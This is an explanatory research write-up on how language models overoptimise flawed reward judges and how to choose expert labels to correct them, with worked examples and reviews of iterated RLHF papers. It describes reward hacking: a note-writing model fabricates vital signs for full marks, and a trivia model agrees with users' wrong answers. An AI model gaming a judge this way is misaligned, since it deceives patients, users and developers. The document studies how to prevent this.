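Suppose the starting model produces a single good output 99% of the time and one of 100 bad outputs the other 1%. The good output has a true reward of 0, and the judge scores it correctly. Each bad output has a true reward of −1, but the judge gives it +1. The judge's mean squared error on the starting model's outputs is only 0.04, but training against this judge with $\lambda=0.1$ produces a model that gives bad outputs 99.6% of the time.

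Suppose experts label some outputs, and each label corrects the judge on that output alone. By a theorem of Dandapanthula and colleagues, if the experts label about 7,100 of the starting model's outputs, then with 95% confidence the trained model still gives bad outputs at least 96% of the time. If they instead label about 1,540 envelope samples, the labels cover every bad output with the same confidence, and the trained model then gives a bad output about once in two million tries.

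Every bad output needs a label, because training leads the model to produce any that lack one. If people label 99 of the 100 bad outputs, the trained model still gives the remaining one 69% of the time. After 7,100 labels on the starting model's outputs, about half of the bad outputs would typically have no label.

The next table compares three sources of labels, using $M=1$ and $S=2$, which is wide enough to include the true reward.

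| Outputs labelled | Worst-case coverage factor | Average labels needed to reach all 100 bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| From the starting model | 10,000 | 52,000 |
| From the model trained against the uncorrected judge | 223 | 521 |
| From the envelope | 101 | 524 |

Labelling outputs from the model trained against the uncorrected judge works as well here as labelling outputs from the envelope, because that model produces all 100 bad outputs equally often. It also needs far fewer draws, since rejection sampling from the envelope would keep only about one draw in 4.8 million.

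### Clinical notes with invented vital signs

In the main experiment, the small language model Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical consultations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness on nine elements, including vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger model, stood in for a physician and supplied the true reward. In one consultation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note gave exact figures for blood pressure, heart rate and three other vital signs. The judge gave the note full marks, while the stronger model rated its quality at 0.5 out of 1.

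Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight notes and had another strong model rewrite the judge's rubric to fix the disagreements. They then trained the note-writer with DPO against the new rubric and tested it on 16 other consultations. The table gives averages over three seeds after 128 training updates.

| | Before training | Labels from the starting model | Labels from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
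| Quality (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Completeness score from the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The 95% interval for the difference in invented vital signs runs from 4.7 to 40.6 percentage points, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. After 32 updates, both rates were 0.5%. An earlier run with older models and one seed gave a similar result, with a rate of 17.4% using labels on the starting model's outputs and 0.2% using envelope labels.

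Eight labels were enough because the rewritten rubric, unlike the labels in the worked example, generalised from them. The rubrics differed mainly in severity. Those based on the starting model's notes lowered a note's score for invented vital signs, while those based on envelope notes gave such a note the lowest score. A note-writer trained on a milder rubric can still earn partial credit when it invents figures.

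Labels on notes from the model trained against the uncorrected judge worked at least as well as labels on notes from the envelope. The next table gives results after 64 updates. The acceptance rate is the target share of draws for the rejection sampler to keep, and a lower rate moves the envelope further from that model.

| Notes labelled | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, out of 192 |
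|---|---|---|
| From the starting model | 0.589 | 29 |
| Envelope, 50% acceptance | 0.630 | 11 |
| Envelope, 80% acceptance | 0.666 | 4 |
| From the model trained against the uncorrected judge | 0.680 | 1 |

The quality scores in the last two rows are too close to separate with three seeds, so the table provides no evidence that the envelope's extra weight on rare outputs helped. At 80% acceptance, 17 of the 24 notes it selected were the same as the other method's. Most of the benefit came from labelling the kinds of outputs that optimisation against the judge produces.

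### Agreeing with a mistaken user

The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers could easily calculate the best penalised policy without training a model.

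The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimising the uncorrected judge with $\lambda=0.25$ raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels, the error rate was 33.5% when the labelled outputs came from the starting model, 4.8% when they came from the model optimised for the uncorrected judge, and 2.1% with envelope labels. The starting model nearly always gave the correct answer, so labels on its outputs rarely revealed that the judge overrated the wrong one.

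The comparison matters more here than the absolute number of labels. The 58 questions had only 116 answers in total, so an expert could have marked every answer once with fewer than half of the 256 labels. An expert can't mark every possible output when the outputs are whole documents.

The envelope had a larger advantage in simulations where the judge overrated four bad outputs by very different amounts. The model optimised for the uncorrected judge mostly produced the most overrated output, so labels on its outputs rarely covered the other three. Even 64 of these labels reduced regret only from about 4.0 to somewhat above 3.4, whereas regret was below 0.2 with 64 envelope labels.

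### How close the judge has to be

The theory assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie in $F$, near the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this "typically cannot be verified". A developer can make it true by choosing wide limits, as the researchers did in both experiments. In the clinical task, all rewards were between 0 and 1, so no difference from the judge could have a variance above 1 or a range above 2, and the researchers set $M$ to 1 and $S$ to at least 2. In the sycophancy task, $M=1.5$ and $S=3$ were also wide enough to include every possible reward. The experiments therefore do not show what happens when the assumption fails.

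For example, suppose a starting model gives each of two bad outputs with probability 0.001 and a good one otherwise. The judge scores the bad outputs 1 and 0.5, although both should score −1, and correctly scores the good output 0. With $\lambda=0.1$, the model trained against this judge gives the first bad output 95% of the time and the second 0.6% of the time. If people label 20 of its outputs, there is a 12% chance that they see the second bad output. With $M=1$ and $S=2$, the envelope gives all three outputs nearly equal probability, so 20 outputs sampled from it almost certainly include the second bad one. If the developer underestimates the judge's error and sets $S$ to 0.1, the chance falls to 27%.

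Wide limits have their own drawback, because the envelope also gives weight to rare outputs that are harmless. In the simulations with unequal errors, removing 90% of the regret took up to 16 labels when there was one harmless output and up to 64 when there were 13. A language model can produce far more harmless outputs than anyone could label. In the clinical task, the researchers chose $S$ to reach the target acceptance rate rather than basing it on an estimate of the judge's error. This kept the envelope close to the model trained against the uncorrected judge, but lost much of the protection that the theory predicts against errors of different sizes.

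### Labelling in rounds

Repeating the process can also find errors of different sizes. In the example, the first round of labels would probably correct the judge on the first bad output. The next trained model would then give the second bad output 13% of the time, and another 20 labels would have a 94% chance of finding it. Iterated preference learning works this way. In each round, people label the current policy's outputs, then the developer refits the reward model and trains the policy again.

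Labelling new samples from the policy cannot find every error. If the reward model scores a good output too low, training moves the policy away from that output, so new samples seldom include it. Keeping the old labels helps because they were collected when the policy still produced it.

Gao and colleagues used their scaling law for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. A policy that travels a distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ in a single round has a true reward of $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$. If it covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the total is

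$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

The last term is the gain from splitting the training into rounds. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the reward from a single round peaks at 1.36, at $d\approx2.7$. Two rounds over the same distance give 2.30, and four give 3.24. The gain comes only from the $\beta$ term, so iteration should not reduce the loss from random errors that Gao and colleagues associate with $\alpha$.

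The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. It must fail for very short rounds, because the gain given by the formula grows without limit as rounds get shorter.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a gold reward model instead of people to label outputs. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The best results came from pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from its original weights each time. The gap between the learned and gold scores shrank from round to round, but some overoptimisation remained, and the gains flattened after about three rounds.

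Pooling also adds data, so it does not show whether fresh outputs help by themselves. In a separate test, Wolf and colleagues fitted each reward model only to the latest round's comparisons. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at a KL divergence above 200 nats, where it had turned negative in the first round. Both rounds used the same amount of data, so this is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters.

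The experiment does not test the formula directly, because distances do not add up when the policy is restarted, and the reward models became more robust, which probably changed the coefficients. The shrinking gains are consistent with $\log k$, which rises by 0.69 in the second round, 0.41 in the third and 0.29 in the fourth. But continuing from the previous policy, which is closer to what Gao and colleagues assumed, did worst. Policies trained this way often failed to recover after overoptimising in one round, and their average gold score did not exceed zero in the last two rounds.

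*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025) compares one round of training with three on the same 60,000 instructions. The length-corrected win rate was 35.9% after one round and 37.5% after three. The first of the three rounds added 13.7 points, and the next two added 3.2 and 3.4. A reward model scored the new outputs in each round, so these gains do not show how much new human labels would add.

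Iteration takes a lot of computing time. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, each four-round run took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, even with a very small policy. If a developer retrains from scratch each round on all the comparisons collected so far, eight equal rounds process 4.5 times as many comparisons as a single run on the full set.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining from scratch by making a small update to both models after every 64 comparisons. It also models the uncertainty in the reward and uses that uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated human choices, this method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that one million labels would match ordinary training on one billion.

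Frequent labels did not guarantee stable training. With earlier online algorithms, performance collapsed after a number of updates. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that reinforces each response, so the collapse may have come from the training algorithm rather than from errors in the reward model. Their approach needs fewer labels and less computing time, but people must be available to label responses throughout training.

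Companies also retrain reward models repeatedly for deployed products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's social chat models, with new reward models trained on fresh conversations. In week-long trials, seven of the eight generations released to the public increased user engagement. The trials had no comparison group with an unchanged reward model, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from retraining the reward model. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of whether a conversation was good for the user.

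### Corrections without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues reweight old comparisons towards the current policy, which requires no new labels. They justify the reweighting by assuming that the reward model cannot represent the true reward everywhere.

Weighting the comparisons can greatly increase the number needed. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's excess loss under the current policy that is proportional to $W/\sqrt N$, where $W$ is the largest weight and $N$ is the number of comparisons. If the policy has made two responses 100 times as likely, a comparison between them has a weight of 10,000. Keeping the bound unchanged would then take 100 million times as many comparisons as when every weight is 1. Weighting also can't recover the true reward of a response that nobody has labelled.

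This explains why they flattened the weights so heavily in practice, raising them to the power 0.001. Powers of 0.01 and 0.03 did not improve the results. The method requires refitting the reward model at each stage. It also requires the probability of each labelled response under the policy that produced it, which is not available for datasets such as UltraFeedback.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the policy's current responses during training, and reports faster training and better results on a held-out dataset. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model with comparisons between the new policy and the previous one. The reward model was slightly better when its training data also included earlier comparisons labelled by the original reward model.

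*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) proposed giving the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a response. A small added module combines these states with the reward model's own representation of the text. After each policy update, the method retrains only this module and the final scoring layer. This adds little computation to training, but the method can only be used when the policy's hidden states are accessible.

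With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the length-corrected win rate rose from 28.4% with a fixed reward model to 34.5% with the new method. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the hidden states supplied useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

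Huang and colleagues train the reward model on its own rankings. For each prompt, they treat the response it scores highest as preferred and the one it scores lowest as rejected. If the reward model mistakenly scores a padded answer highest, training reinforces the mistake. The held-out comparisons do not rule this out, because they do not measure the reward model's accuracy on the trained policy's outputs.
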